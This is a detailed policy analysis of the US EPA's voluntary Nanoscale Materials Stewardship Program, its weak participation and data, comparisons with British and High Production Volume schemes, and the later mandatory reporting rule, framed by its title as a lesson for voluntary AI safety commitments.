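# EPA's Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program and What It Suggests About Voluntary AI Commitments

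## What EPA asked nanomaterial firms to do, 2005–2008

On 28 January 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, a voluntary effort to learn about very small engineered materials from the firms that made or used them. EPA asked firms to submit safety information they already held (the Basic Program) and to sponsor new tests (the In-Depth Program). By December 2008, 29 companies and trade associations had submitted information and four companies had agreed to join the In-Depth Program. In January 2017 EPA issued a rule that made reporting mandatory. The episode is relevant to AI because AI companies have also promised to share safety information that no law required them to share. EPA had legal powers but tried asking first, and it estimated in advance how many firms would respond and then published how many did.

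### Small particles and a gap in the law

EPA's *Concept Paper for the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program under TSCA*, published in July 2007, described nanoscale materials as those with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Manufacturers were already using them in paints, electronics and stain-free clothing.

Particle size can change a chemical's hazard because reactions happen at surfaces, and smaller particles have more surface per gram. A gram of spheres 10 nanometres across has 100 times the surface area of a gram of spheres 1,000 nanometres across. EPA also listed altered solubility, toxicity different from that of the bulk material, and an ability to cross the skin, the placenta and the blood-brain barrier. A year into the program, EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) acknowledged that the properties that make these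 materials useful may also make some of them dangerous, and that there was too little information to assess the risks fully.

The US law on industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), handles this badly. EPA keeps a list of chemicals in US commerce, called the TSCA Inventory. A chemical on the list is "existing" and any other is "new", and a firm must normally notify EPA before making or importing a new chemical commercially. Whether a firm has to do this for a nanomaterial therefore depends on whether the material counts as the same chemical as one already on the list. The statute defines a chemical substance by its "molecular identity", which EPA explained in *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008) that it takes to mean the kinds and numbers of atoms, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space. This definition doesn't include particle size, so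 under EPA's reading, grinding a powder more finely does not make it a different chemical.

Titanium dioxide, for example, is a white pigment that has long been on the Inventory. Its nanoscale form has the same molecular identity as the coarse pigment, so it counts as an existing substance, and a firm could start selling it without telling EPA. But carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, have no larger counterpart with the same molecular identity (EPA already treats graphite and diamond as separate substances, though both are pure carbon). A nanotube that is not on the Inventory is therefore new, and its maker has to file a notice. Once EPA lists a new substance, the listing covers every size of it.

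Richard Denison, a senior scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund), attacked this reasoning in his *Statement of Richard A. Denison, Ph.D., Senior Scientist* (2007). EPA already distinguished two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, although both are aggregates of the same molecule, so he argued that it could also distinguish materials by particle size. EPA had a partial answer, which was that atoms are arranged differently in the two crystals but not in coarse and fine particles of the same crystal. That made its test consistent, but it still left out size, the one feature that made the materials commercially interesting and possibly hazardous. J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official, complained in analytica-world's *Are nanoscale materials new or existing chemical substances* that the agency could not identify which substances were nanomaterials,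 let alone decide which were harmful.

Four of EPA's powers under TSCA matter to the story:

- A premanufacture notice is what a firm must file at least 90 days before it starts making or importing a new chemical. EPA can then ask for more data or impose controls.
- A significant new use rule obliges firms to notify EPA before they put a chemical to a use the rule names. It can apply to existing chemicals, so EPA could in principle have used one to bring nanoscale forms under review.
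- A section 8(a) rule makes firms report information they have or can reasonably obtain, such as production volumes, uses and exposures.
- A section 4 rule makes firms carry out tests and submit the results.

None of these was easy to use on nanomaterials. A significant new use rule cannot cover an existing use, so EPA would first have had to find out which uses already existed. By Denison's count, the agency had issued only about 40 such rules for existing chemicals by May 2006, against more than 1,300 for new ones by the end of 2005. Section 8(a) exempts small manufacturers, and 80 percent of nanotechnology manufacturers in a survey EPA relied on had fewer than 20 staff.

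### From a public meeting to a program

EPA held its first public meeting on the subject on 23 June 2005. In the meeting notice, quoted in comments by Beyond Pesticides, another campaign group, the agency was already suggesting a voluntary pilot for nanoscale materials that were existing chemicals and might reach the market without notification.

EPA then turned to a standing group of outside advisers, the National Pollution Prevention and Toxics Advisory Committee (NPPTAC). Ten members from large and small companies, environmental groups and an animal welfare organisation worked on a proposal over the summer. In their September draft, NPPTAC (2005), they already used the two-part structure and expected more of firms than EPA eventually did. A firm in the basic part would report what it knew, generate any missing data on simple physical characteristics such as particle size and solubility,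 and adopt basic protective practices. The members suggested that EPA might in return excuse the firm from reporting the same information again under a later section 8 rule.

The committee sent its final paper to the head of EPA on 22 November 2005, as Bergeson recorded in *EPA's NPPTAC Recommends Framework for Voluntary Nanomaterials Program*. According to Denison, who sat on the work group, the paper called for a sign-up period of 6 to 12 months and for EPA to develop mandatory reporting rules at the same time as a backstop.

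The committee also proposed ways to judge the program afterwards. As EPA later summarised them, they were:

- the rate of participation;
- the amount and quality of the information participants generated;
- the adequacy and potential effectiveness of existing risk management practices;
- the lessons to be drawn, including which regulatory changes, if any, nanoscale materials needed.

The committee attached no numbers to these tests, but EPA had to produce some because a US agency must estimate the paperwork before it collects information from the public. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* estimated that about 600 firms were eligible, 120 of them large and 480 small. It assumed that half of the large firms and a quarter of the small ones would take part, for a total of 180. With two materials from each large firm and one from each small firm, that came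 to 240 submissions over three years, plus 15 substances in the testing part. These were planning assumptions, and the 600 was shaky because it derived from a count of nanotechnology companies worldwide, but they are the nearest thing to a forecast to compare with the results.

Almost a year later, in October 2006, EPA invited stakeholders to help design the program. EPA (2007) did not release the concept paper for comment until 12 July 2007. A public meeting followed in August and a scientific consultation in September. The launch notice, EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), set out the final design.

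The basic part became less demanding over these drafts. By the time of the concept paper, EPA had dropped the duty to fill in missing physical data, though it still expected participants to agree to run a risk management program. In the launch notice, it only encouraged firms without a risk management plan to consider writing one. The timetable, however, became stricter. The concept paper had no deadline for firms, and commenters warned that participants in voluntary schemes often wait until the late stages to send anything. EPA responded by setting a six-month target of 28 July 2008.

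### What the two parts involved

EPA opened the Basic Program to researchers and to any firm that made, imported, modified or processed engineered nanoscale materials, or used them to manufacture a product. It asked participants for whatever they knew or could reasonably find out about a material's physical and chemical characteristics, its hazards, its uses, the exposure of workers and others, and the precautions the firm took. Participants did not have to produce new data, and each company could decide how much to take part. EPA offered a form adapted from the premanufacture notice, but firms could leave parts of it blank or not use it. The agency estimated the work at about 153 hours and $8,000 per material. Describing human exposure and environmental release was by far the largest item, at 67 hours.

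Under the In-Depth Program, EPA asked a firm, or a group of firms sharing the cost, to sponsor a representative material and work out a plan with the agency. The plan might cover toxicity tests, measurements of how the material moves through the environment, workplace monitoring, or checks on whether protective equipment worked. EPA estimated that the paperwork for each substance would take 2,500 hours and cost nearly $127,000, not counting the laboratory tests.

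Firms could claim their submissions as confidential business information, which EPA would protect as it protects trade secrets filed under TSCA. EPA asked firms to do this sparingly, because the more they claimed as confidential, the less it could show the public of what it had learned. Firms could also check a box on the form to let EPA share confidential material with foreign governments that would protect it.

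A participating firm might receive feedback from EPA's scientists, and the agency would name the firm on a web page if the firm did not object. Small firms could get help understanding TSCA. Some commenters had asked EPA to exempt participants from future reporting rules and not to penalize those who discovered that they should have filed a premanufacture notice. EPA replied that taking part would not exempt anyone from TSCA requirements. If a submission showed that a firm was making an unreported new chemical, EPA would inform it of the legal requirements and the agency's enforcement policy, so joining could expose a firm to trouble it would have avoided by staying out.

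Firms that stayed out faced no direct penalty. The only pressure to join was the prospect of regulation, since EPA announced that data from the first six months would be "a factor" in deciding whether to use its information-gathering powers. In *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008), the law firm WilmerHale warned clients of a very real risk that low participation would lead to a more burdensome section 8(a) rule. But such a rule would apply to firms whether or not they had volunteered, and one firm's submission would do little to prevent it. The prospect of a rule therefore gave a small company little reason to go first and commit 153 hours of staff time.

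### The dispute before launch

EPA argued that a voluntary program would let it learn quickly what was on the market. In *Good Governance*, the lawyer Lynn Bergeson (2007) thought EPA had good reason to start voluntarily, and she urged firms to join early and in large numbers. Doing so, she argued, would keep public trust in the technology, give EPA the data it needed, and show that heavier rules were unnecessary.

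Denison had supported a voluntary program in 2005 as a stopgap, because he accepted that reporting rules take a long time to finish. His support was on the understanding that the program would be short and that EPA would write the rules in the meantime. By August 2007, hundreds of consumer products containing nanomaterials were on sale, and the concept paper included neither a deadline nor reporting rules. Denison withdrew his organisation's support for the basic part of the program and asked for immediate mandatory reporting.

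Denison had some evidence from abroad. The United Kingdom had opened a similar scheme in September 2006 and received nine submissions in nine months, seven of them from companies. A voluntary survey in Denmark had drawn too few responses to be worth publishing. WilmerHale gave the British total as nine after 16 months, so if both counts are right, the scheme received no more submissions in the last seven of those months. Denison also worried that if only the more visible or more responsible companies volunteered, EPA would get a skewed picture of the industry, which could be worse than knowing it had no picture at all.

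Much of the disagreement was over how the threat of a rule affects a firm. Bergeson expected companies to volunteer to show that no rule was needed. Denison argued in his longer written submission, *Comments on EPA's "Concept Paper for the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program"* (Denison, 2007), that a rule which might never come gives a company every reason to "lie in the weeds" while others volunteer and attract scrutiny. A rule already in preparation would remove that advantage. His argument fits the incentives EPA offered better than Bergeson's, and the British figures supported it, although they came from a single scheme in a smaller economy and were not conclusive.

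Several commenters wanted EPA to concentrate on regulation. Others asked it to write rules while running the voluntary program, as the advisory committee had recommended. EPA answered that it would continue to consider when and how to use its powers. It launched the program in January 2008 without a reporting rule under way.

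## What firms submitted and how EPA judged it, 2008–2009

EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations about the program by letter, by phone or in person, and its staff spoke about it at more than 30 meetings. By the target date of 28 July 2008, EPA had received submissions from 16 companies and trade associations on 91 nanoscale materials. By 8 December the totals had risen to 29 submitters and 123 materials, and another seven companies had promised to submit. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) reports that the program closed in December 2009 with 31 companies and 132 materials. Several of the seven companies evidently never submitted anything.

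| | EPA's planning assumption | July 2008 | December 2008 | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitters, Basic Program | 180 | 16 | 29 | 31 |
| Materials, Basic Program | 240 | 91 | 123 | 132 |
| In-Depth Program | 15 substances | 1 firm | 4 firms | 4 firms |

EPA's assumptions covered three years, and the program ran for two. The missing year can't explain much of the gap, because hardly anyone joined in the second year.

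### What was in the submissions

The program came closer to its target for materials than for firms, mostly because of Strem Chemicals. The company accounts for about 64 of the entries in EPA's December list, roughly half the total. Many are versions of the same metal, such as gold particles prepared with sugar, starch or gelatin. The other 28 submitters, including BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric, reported about 60 materials, a quarter of the number EPA had planned for.

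Most submissions described a material's physical and chemical properties, its actual or intended uses, how the firm made it and what precautions the firm took. Very few included studies of toxicity or of environmental fate (where a material goes after release and what becomes of it). The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) put the share of materials with such data at a few percent at most. The Basic Program asked only for information that firms already had, so the lack of studies doesn't show that they were hiding results. Denison, in *Nano Confessions*, took the gap as confirmation that few nanomaterials had been properly studied. But EPA could not tell whether a missing study had been withheld or never done, and it did not know whether each participant had reported all of its materials.

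Confidentiality claims also limited what the public could learn. In EPA's list, seven of the 29 submitters withheld the chemical name of everything they reported, and two of those seven also withheld their own names. Kuzma and Kuzhabekova's *Nanotechnology, voluntary oversight, and corporate social performance* found that older and larger participants tended to supply more of the requested information, including on health and safety, and to claim less of it as confidential.

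One company had joined the In-Depth Program at the six-month mark. By December there were four: SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals and Unidym, all with carbon nanotubes, and Selah Technologies, with a carbon nanoparticle. Joining committed them to little at that stage, because EPA planned to start discussing test plans with them only in early 2009. No firm offered to sponsor tests on silver, titanium dioxide or any other material not based on carbon. EPA regarded nanotubes as new chemicals and could demand test data on them anyway, so the three nanotube firms may have joined because volunteering added little to their burden.

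### How much of the market EPA had heard about

EPA needed a list of the nanomaterials in US commerce to judge how complete the submissions were. It knew of no such list, so it built a rough one from two databases compiled for other purposes.

The first was a catalogue of nanomaterials for sale, run by the company Nanowerk. EPA started with 2,084 entries, removed materials that were outside the program's scope or would count as new chemicals, and grouped the rest by molecular identity. That left 1,332 materials based on 199 existing chemicals. EPA then called a chemical "commercially relevant" if the catalogue showed at least five product forms of it. About 55 chemicals met that threshold.

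The other database was an inventory of consumer products kept by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. It listed 606 products whose makers claimed, or seemed to claim, that the products contained nanomaterials. EPA could identify or reasonably guess the material in 467 of them. EPA counted a chemical in this inventory as commercially relevant if it was in at least one product, and 48 chemicals qualified.

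After merging both lists with the submissions, EPA counted 91 commercially relevant existing chemicals. Firms had reported 28 of these, or 31 percent, to the program. They reported commercial production for only 15 of the 28 (16 percent of the 91) and described the other 13 only as research materials.

| What EPA counted | Total found | In the submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chemicals with a nanoscale form, including research materials | 234 | 34 | 15% |
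| Commercially relevant existing chemicals | 91 | 28 | 31% |
| The same, reported as in commercial production | 91 | 15 | 16% |
| Individual commercial materials | over 1,000 | not stated | about 10% |

The figure for individual materials is much lower because one chemical can come in many nanoscale forms. Titanium dioxide particles of 10 and 20 nanometres with the same crystal structure are two materials but one chemical. A report on either one is enough for the chemical to count as reported, even if dozens of other forms on the market went unreported. The count of materials is more relevant to a regulator worried about effects that depend on size and shape, but it is less reliable because it depends on how finely each database divided its entries.

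None of these percentages is precise. EPA chose the threshold of five product forms because chemicals with only one or a few listings often seemed to be made to order or sold for research. Without the threshold, coverage falls from 31 to 15 percent. The Nanowerk catalogue did not separate research sales from commercial ones, and the Wilson Center relied on advertising, so it missed products whose makers did not advertise their use of nanomaterials. Both included foreign goods, as well as products that TSCA does not cover, such as cosmetics and pesticides. The list of 91 also contained four chemicals that EPA knew to be in commercial production only from firms' reports. Without those four, coverage of the chemicals in the databases was about 24 out of 87, or 28 percent.

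The comparison also covered only submissions received by 1 September 2008, when there were 21 submitters. Later submissions could not have changed the result much, because they added only six chemicals by December. Even if all six were on the list of 91, coverage would have reached only 37 percent.

EPA's exclusion of new chemicals matters more, because it removed carbon nanotubes, which seven of the 29 submitters had reported. The law firm blog Technology Law Source (2009) complained that EPA gave no good reason for this. EPA did face a practical obstacle, since it had not decided how to tell one kind of nanotube from another, and counting each separately would have added more than 400 chemicals from Nanowerk alone. The exclusion also kept the comparison to the materials for which the program mattered most, because makers of new chemicals already had to notify EPA, and the agency had received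 more than 50 such notices for nanoscale materials since January 2005. However, the coverage figures describe only existing chemicals and are not shares of the whole nanomaterials market.

### The dispute over success

EPA's interim report, published in January 2009, concluded that the program "can be considered successful", mainly because participants had supplied much information that EPA would not otherwise have obtained within a year, especially on what firms were making and how they protected their workers. EPA also said that the program had helped it design any future reporting rules and find companies that should have filed notices. It noted that participants had reported 12 of the 14 materials in an international testing program run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This is weak evidence of coverage, because the 14 were broad classes, such as silver nanoparticles and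 carbon black, and one report was enough to count a class as covered.

The same report then listed the program's shortcomings. The submissions left out "nearly two-thirds" of the relevant chemicals (63 of 91 by EPA's own figures, slightly more than two-thirds) and about 90 percent of the individual materials. A number of submissions had no exposure or hazard data. EPA inferred from the response to the In-Depth Program that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

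The Environmental Defense Fund used these admissions to argue that the voluntary approach had failed. Denison said EPA had "squandered precious time" on a program that people who knew the subject had warned would not work.

The results on the four measures the committee had suggested for judging the program favour the critics. Participation was about a sixth of what EPA had assumed. The submissions gave useful information about which materials existed and who made them, but poor information about whether they were dangerous. EPA put off analysing how complete or usable the submissions were until a final report due in early 2010, and Abbott and colleagues noted that the report had still not appeared two years later. EPA had descriptions of firms' risk management practices, but said it still needed to understand whether those practices were adequate.

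The program did better on the committee's last test, which was what EPA could learn from it. EPA learned that it would not get toxicity data by asking, and said it would consider using its legal powers instead. It also got a clearer idea of what to ask on a reporting form. A six-month program with a rule already in preparation, as the committee had proposed, would probably have produced most of these gains sooner. EPA's claim of success is defensible only if the aim was to make a start. The program's stated purpose was to give regulatory decisions a firmer scientific basis, which required hazard and exposure data that EPA mostly did not get.

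### Why most firms stayed out

Abbott and colleagues give the fullest account of why firms did not join. Many of the reasons they list came from industry and government participants at a conference at Arizona State University in March 2011, so the account is informed testimony given after the event, not a survey of the firms that declined. They report that many companies saw few benefits in joining and some possible drawbacks, such as attention from regulators, activists and the media. Companies did not know how EPA would use their data, particularly in the In-Depth Program. Some were unsure whether their products counted as nanotechnology, and others did not want their products to be counted that way. EPA also lacked a good list of the companies involved, and the industry was too varied for one or two trade associations to represent it.

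British evidence points to similar worries. The UK Government's *Nanotechnologies* (2010), a summary of evidence from 41 respondents, warned that companies might be reluctant to share information because of concerns about confidentiality, the cost of fully assessing risks, and penalties if risks came to light later. Groves, Frater and colleagues (2009) interviewed 15 companies for *An examination of the nature and application among the nanotechnologies industries* and also identified perceived costs and intellectual property as obstacles, although they studied voluntary responsibility in general, not the decision to report.

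It is harder to say how much each of these factors mattered in the US. Cost fits the finding that larger firms supplied more, since the paperwork was a greater burden for small firms. Confidentiality is a weaker explanation, since EPA offered protection and participants used it freely. Confidentiality concerns may still have deterred firms that did not trust the protection or did not want to tell anyone that they used nanomaterials.

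Taking part carried legal risk. EPA found 18 materials in the submissions that might be new chemicals, some of them still in research, and it followed up with several companies that needed to file notices or ask EPA whether they had to. Technology Law Source wrote that several participants should be relieved by the report's disclaimer that its findings were not official policy. There is no direct evidence that any firm stayed out for this reason. The 18 materials show at most that a cautious lawyer would have had grounds to advise staying out.

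The explanation that firms submitted what they did because they faced no penalty, and because no rule seemed likely soon, is also an inference from their incentives. Two other voluntary programs help to test it.

### The British scheme

Britain's environment department, Defra, ran its Voluntary Reporting Scheme from September 2006 to September 2008. Denison (2009), in *Nano reporting goes mandatory*, gives a total of 11 submissions, while Auplat (2013), in *Nanotechnology policy making*, gives 13. Denison took his figure from Defra's seventh quarterly report, and EPA broke it down as nine submissions from industry and two from universities. Auplat counts 11 from industry and two from universities over the full two years, so two more industry submissions probably arrived after the seventh report.

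The timing of the submissions was also odd. Defra had received six by April 2007 and believed that more were on the way (Bergeson 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The total then reached nine and stayed there until at least May 2008 (Bergeson 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The last four came around the time the scheme closed. This fits the warning EPA had received about late volunteers.

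British firms did not have to worry about TSCA's rules on new chemicals, but they also stayed away from their country's voluntary scheme. That suggests the US program could have drawn a poor response even without the legal risk, though the risk may have made it worse. In both schemes, firms gained little by joining and lost nothing by staying out. Several respondents to the UK Government who favoured reporting said the voluntary scheme was not working satisfactorily and a mandatory one might do better.

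### The High Production Volume Challenge

An earlier voluntary EPA program, the High Production Volume Challenge, drew a much better response. It began in 1998 and asked companies to "sponsor" chemicals that the US made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. A sponsor promised to publish a basic set of hazard data on its chemical and to fill any gaps. EPA later counted sponsors for 2,222 of the roughly 2,800 chemicals on the list, 1,371 directly and 851 through a parallel international program. More than 400 companies took part in the direct program.

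This was a larger commitment than the Basic Program, so a dislike of effort cannot fully explain why nanomaterial firms held back. But it was smaller than it sounds. *High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison 2007) found that sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10 percent of the required data items and filled the rest with existing studies, estimates and data from similar chemicals.

The big difference was that EPA said it would write a rule requiring tests on chemicals that had no sponsor. Companies had until 1 December 1999 to sign up. EPA promised to leave any chemical with a full commitment out of the proposed rule, and to drop it from the final rule if the commitment came after the proposal. A company could therefore keep its own chemical out of the rule by volunteering, an option nanomaterial firms did not have. Sponsors could also propose to group similar chemicals together, which they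 could not do under a rule. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*, more than 190 companies had made commitments on over 1,100 chemicals well before the deadline.

Chemicals that reached high volumes after the Challenge began provide some further evidence. They were not on the original list, and the chemical industry set up its own extension for them. Denison found that companies had sponsored only 40 percent of the nearly 600 eligible chemicals, whereas just 10 percent of the original list still lacked a sponsor.

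Besides the threat, the Challenge had several advantages that the nanomaterials program lacked. EPA had a fixed list of chemicals, so anyone could see which ones had no sponsor, and campaigners published reports on these "orphans". The companies were mostly established manufacturers with experience of working through consortia, and they could use internationally agreed test methods. The comparison supports the view that firms join when volunteering lets them escape a specific threat, but it cannot show that such a threat would have been enough to bring in hundreds of small companies that EPA could not list.

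Signing up did not guarantee that the data arrived, either. In Environmental Defense's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004), Denison had called the Challenge as a whole "incredibly successful". Three years later, he gave the industry a B+ for sponsorship but an F for final submissions. More than a fifth of the sponsored chemicals lacked even a first submission, although final data had been due by the end of 2004. EPA had also been slow to carry out its threat; it had test rules for only 16 of the 265 orphans. More than 12 years after the sign-up deadline, the Environmental Defense Fund (2012) was still commenting on a proposed rule for the last 45.

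## From voluntary reporting to a legal duty, 2009 to today

In its interim report of January 2009, EPA said only that it would consider two rules to get the information firms had not volunteered: a section 8(a) rule for data on production, uses and exposure, and a section 4 rule for the missing tests. The program closed that December, and EPA seems never to have published the final report it had promised. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), the rule that made reporting compulsory, still cites the interim report for the program's results.

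### Three planned rules

In autumn 2009 EPA announced that it would reconsider its policy of ignoring particle size when it decides whether a chemical is new. It then chose a different route to a similar result, as part of a package of three rules. The best account of the package is GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. EPA officials told GAO that they would propose all three rules in December 2010:

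- A significant new use rule would cover nanoscale versions of chemicals already on the TSCA Inventory, so that EPA could review them much as it reviews new chemicals.
- A section 8(a) rule would collect production volumes, manufacturing methods, exposure data and existing safety studies.
- A section 4 rule would make companies test the health effects of 15 to 20 nanomaterials, including carbon nanotubes, nanoclays and nanoscale aluminium.

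GAO expected problems with each of EPA's plans. Many uses of nanomaterials were no longer new, so a rule on new uses would not cover them, and the reporting rule would miss small manufacturers. To require tests, EPA had to show either that a material might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and that people or the environment were substantially exposed to it. Nanomaterials were poorly understood and often made in small volumes, so EPA might be unable to show either. GAO still recommended that EPA complete its plans, and EPA agreed.

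On 19 November 2010 EPA sent the significant new use rule to the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews important federal rules before agencies propose them. According to GAO, EPA received comments from other parts of the government in May and June 2011 and had answered the last of them by 21 July, but the draft was still under review in June 2014. EPA merged it with the reporting rule, then went ahead with only the reporting part. GAO closed its recommendation as "not implemented".

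The Environmental Defense Fund, a party to the dispute, blamed the slow progress on opposition from industry and from other parts of the federal government. GAO's dates support the claim about opposition within the government, since EPA had answered the comments three years before the June 2014 check, but they don't show who objected or why.

EPA issued significant new use rules for particular carbon nanotubes. In 2008 it had reached agreements with one manufacturer that limited how the company could make and use its nanotubes, and the rules extended such limits to anyone else making the same material. But these nanotubes were new chemicals, so the rules did not cover nanoscale forms of existing chemicals.

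EPA probably never issued the general test rule under section 4. Its web page *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, updated in August 2025, lists the reporting rule and the notices for new chemicals as the two parts of its approach and mentions no general test rule. GAO counted its recommendation on data-gathering and testing as implemented because of the reporting rule, although that rule requires no tests. EPA has obtained some tests through its orders on new chemicals. Orders for carbon nanotubes typically require or recommend a 90-day inhalation study, according to the US entry in OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials* (2019).

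### What companies have to report

EPA proposed the reporting rule on 6 April 2015 and published the final version on 12 January 2017. The rule was due to take effect on 12 May, but on that day EPA postponed it to 14 August so it could publish guidance first. Companies then had a year to report any material they had made or processed in the previous three years, which made the first deadline 14 August 2018.

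The rule applies to companies that make, import or process a solid chemical if particles of 1 to 100 nanometres make up at least 1 percent of its weight. The company must also be making the material at that size partly for the properties the size gives it, so the rule does not cover a powder that happens to contain a few very small grains. EPA gives the example of gold, which can look red or purple at the nanoscale. A company that makes gold particles for that colour has to report them.

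A company reports each "discrete form" of a chemical separately, so a report on one form no longer counts for the whole chemical. A different shape or coating always makes a discrete form. A change in size does so only if three things are true:

- the company changed its process in order to alter the size or properties of the material;
- the average particle size moved by more than seven standard deviations (a measure of the normal spread in the measurements);
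- at least one of four other properties, such as surface area or surface reactivity, moved by more than seven standard deviations too.

EPA set the threshold this high so that ordinary variation between batches would not trigger new reports. In its example, a material with a surface area of 50 square metres per gram and a standard deviation of 5 would have to reach 85 to meet the last condition. If none of the other properties changed much, a company could raise the surface area by 60 percent, to 80, without having to report a new form. Experts and others had told GAO that for some nanomaterials even a 10 percent change in size might alter toxicity.

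The exemptions are also broad. Companies with annual sales below $11 million don't have to report; EPA had proposed a limit of $4 million, then raised it to account for inflation since 1983. Small quantities made only for research are exempt, as are several kinds of biological material and any new chemical that requires a premanufacture notice instead. EPA had planned to exempt zinc oxide and nanoclays because they were well understood. When makers of other materials asked for the same treatment, EPA reexamined the evidence, decided it had given the existing data too much weight, and dropped both planned exemptions.

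Companies also don't have to resubmit information they gave to the voluntary program. The advisory committee's work group had suggested this exemption in 2005 as a reward for joining, but by 2017 it was too late to attract participants.

A company reports each form only once. It should report a new form 135 days before production starts, or within 30 days of deciding to make it if it decides later than that. It doesn't have to wait for EPA's approval before starting production. It also doesn't have to send updates, so a company that reports a material when it makes kilograms doesn't have to file again under the rule when it makes tonnes.

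Finally, companies have to report only what they know or can reasonably find out. A processor that is unsure what is in a powder may have to ask its supplier, but it doesn't have to test the powder. The rule could therefore fill one of the two gaps the program had left, in information about which materials were on the market and how companies made and handled them. It could not fill the other gap, in toxicity data, because a company with no studies can comply by reporting none. But a company that leaves a relevant study it holds out of a compulsory report is breaking the law, so a blank is better evidence that no study exists than it was under the program.

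### Ninety reports in seven years

EPA had received notifications for 67 nanoscale substances by November 2018, three months after the deadline, according to the OECD survey. The US entry in OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026) records a total of 90 by May 2025, with only one received in the previous year. Most reports were on metals or metal oxides.

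Companies reported 67 substances under the rule, fewer than the 132 materials covered by the voluntary program. The comparison is unfair to the rule, since the 132 included carbon nanotubes and research materials that the rule leaves out, and companies did not have to repeat what they had told the program. Even so, 67 looks low. EPA had estimated that industry would spend about 360,000 hours on the rule in its first year, or more than 5,000 hours for each substance reported. The estimate was deliberately cautious, and companies would have spent some of those hours working out whether the rule applied to them, but EPA probably still expected many more reports.

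The shortfall has several possible explanations. Many manufacturers presumably fell below the sales limit. EPA's earlier count of more than 1,000 commercial materials may have been too high. Some companies may have ignored the rule or decided that it did not cover them. That decision is easy to get wrong and hard for EPA to check because it depends on whether the company wants the material's nanoscale properties. The published totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

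It is also unclear what EPA has done with the reports. In its *Fact Sheet*, the agency promised to use them to decide whether to take further action, including collecting more information. The US entries in the two OECD surveys mention no action resulting from a report. EPA decided from the start not to publish an inventory of nanomaterials based on the reports, though it puts non-confidential details in a public database. The rule is still in force, and EPA has announced that the size limits for exempting small companies need to change.

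EPA has received many more submissions through the new-chemical route, including more than 90 notices for nanomaterials by 2010 and almost 300 by 2025. It has used these notices to restrict releases and require protective equipment, often because it had too little data to judge the risk. The notices reach EPA before production starts, whereas the reports on existing materials arrived after many of those materials were already on sale.

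### Compulsory reporting elsewhere

Other governments also moved from voluntary to mandatory reporting, some faster than EPA. In January 2009, the month of EPA's interim report, California ordered companies that made carbon nanotubes or imported them into the state to submit safety data within a year. Canada planned to require companies to report once on nanomaterials they made or imported in amounts above one kilogram, but GAO found that by May 2010 it was a year past its own target date.

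France has published much fuller results. Since 2013 it has required manufacturers, importers and distributors to declare any nanoscale substance they handle in amounts above 100 grams a year. ANSES, the national agency for food, environmental and workplace safety, runs the register and explains the requirement in *Nanomaterials*. By 30 June 2013 more than 930 organisations had made 3,409 declarations covering 500,000 tonnes of material, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules*. Declarations rose to 10,417 in 2014 and 14,584 in 2015, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *French Ministry Publishes Report on Nanomaterial Registrations Received in 2015*.

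These figures can count the same material more than once, because several companies in a supply chain can declare the same substance and must do so again every year. The number of organisations is a better comparison, and France had about 30 times as many in the first year as the US program attracted in two. The gap reflects the breadth of the French duty as well as its legal force, since the threshold is very low and distributors must also declare. The American rule was also compulsory but drew few reports.

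France had less success with data quality. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Nanomatériaux* reported that ANSES, after assessing the register's first five years, warned that missing or poor data made the declarations hard for health agencies to use. Santé publique France's *Report on the EpiNano National Program* puts the annual total at 300,000 to 400,000 tonnes but says the number of workers who may be exposed is still unknown. The legal duty solved the problem of participation, but much of the difficulty of assessing risk remained.

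### Did the program delay the rule or prepare for it?

EPA issued its final reporting rule eight years after its interim report, and the rule's first deadline came nine years and seven months after that report. The whole process, starting with EPA's first public meeting on nanomaterials, took about 13 years.

| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 – January 2008 | EPA designed the program | 2 years 7 months |
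| January 2008 – December 2009 | The program ran | 1 year 11 months |
| December 2009 – November 2010 | EPA prepared rules | 11 months |
| November 2010 – April 2015 | White House review, mostly, until EPA proposed the reporting rule | 4 years 5 months |
| April 2015 – January 2017 | Public comment and final rule | 1 year 9 months |
| January 2017 – August 2018 | Guidance and first reporting period | 1 year 7 months |

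The November 2010 date is for the significant new use rule. GAO's notes show that the reporting rule was under the same review from some time in 2011, but they don't give the date it arrived.

The program was open for only 11 months of the eight years after the interim report, so it can't account for most of that delay. The delay it did cause came earlier. EPA took about a year to draft a rule once it had decided to regulate, and it could have done that work while designing the program. A draft ready at the launch in January 2008 would have reached the White House almost three years sooner. If every later step had taken as long as it actually did, the final rule would have appeared in early 2014. By this rough estimate, the program caused about three years of delay, and White House review caused more than four.

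Those three years may have mattered more for the significant new use rule, because every product that companies launched while EPA waited for volunteers left fewer uses that the rule could treat as new.

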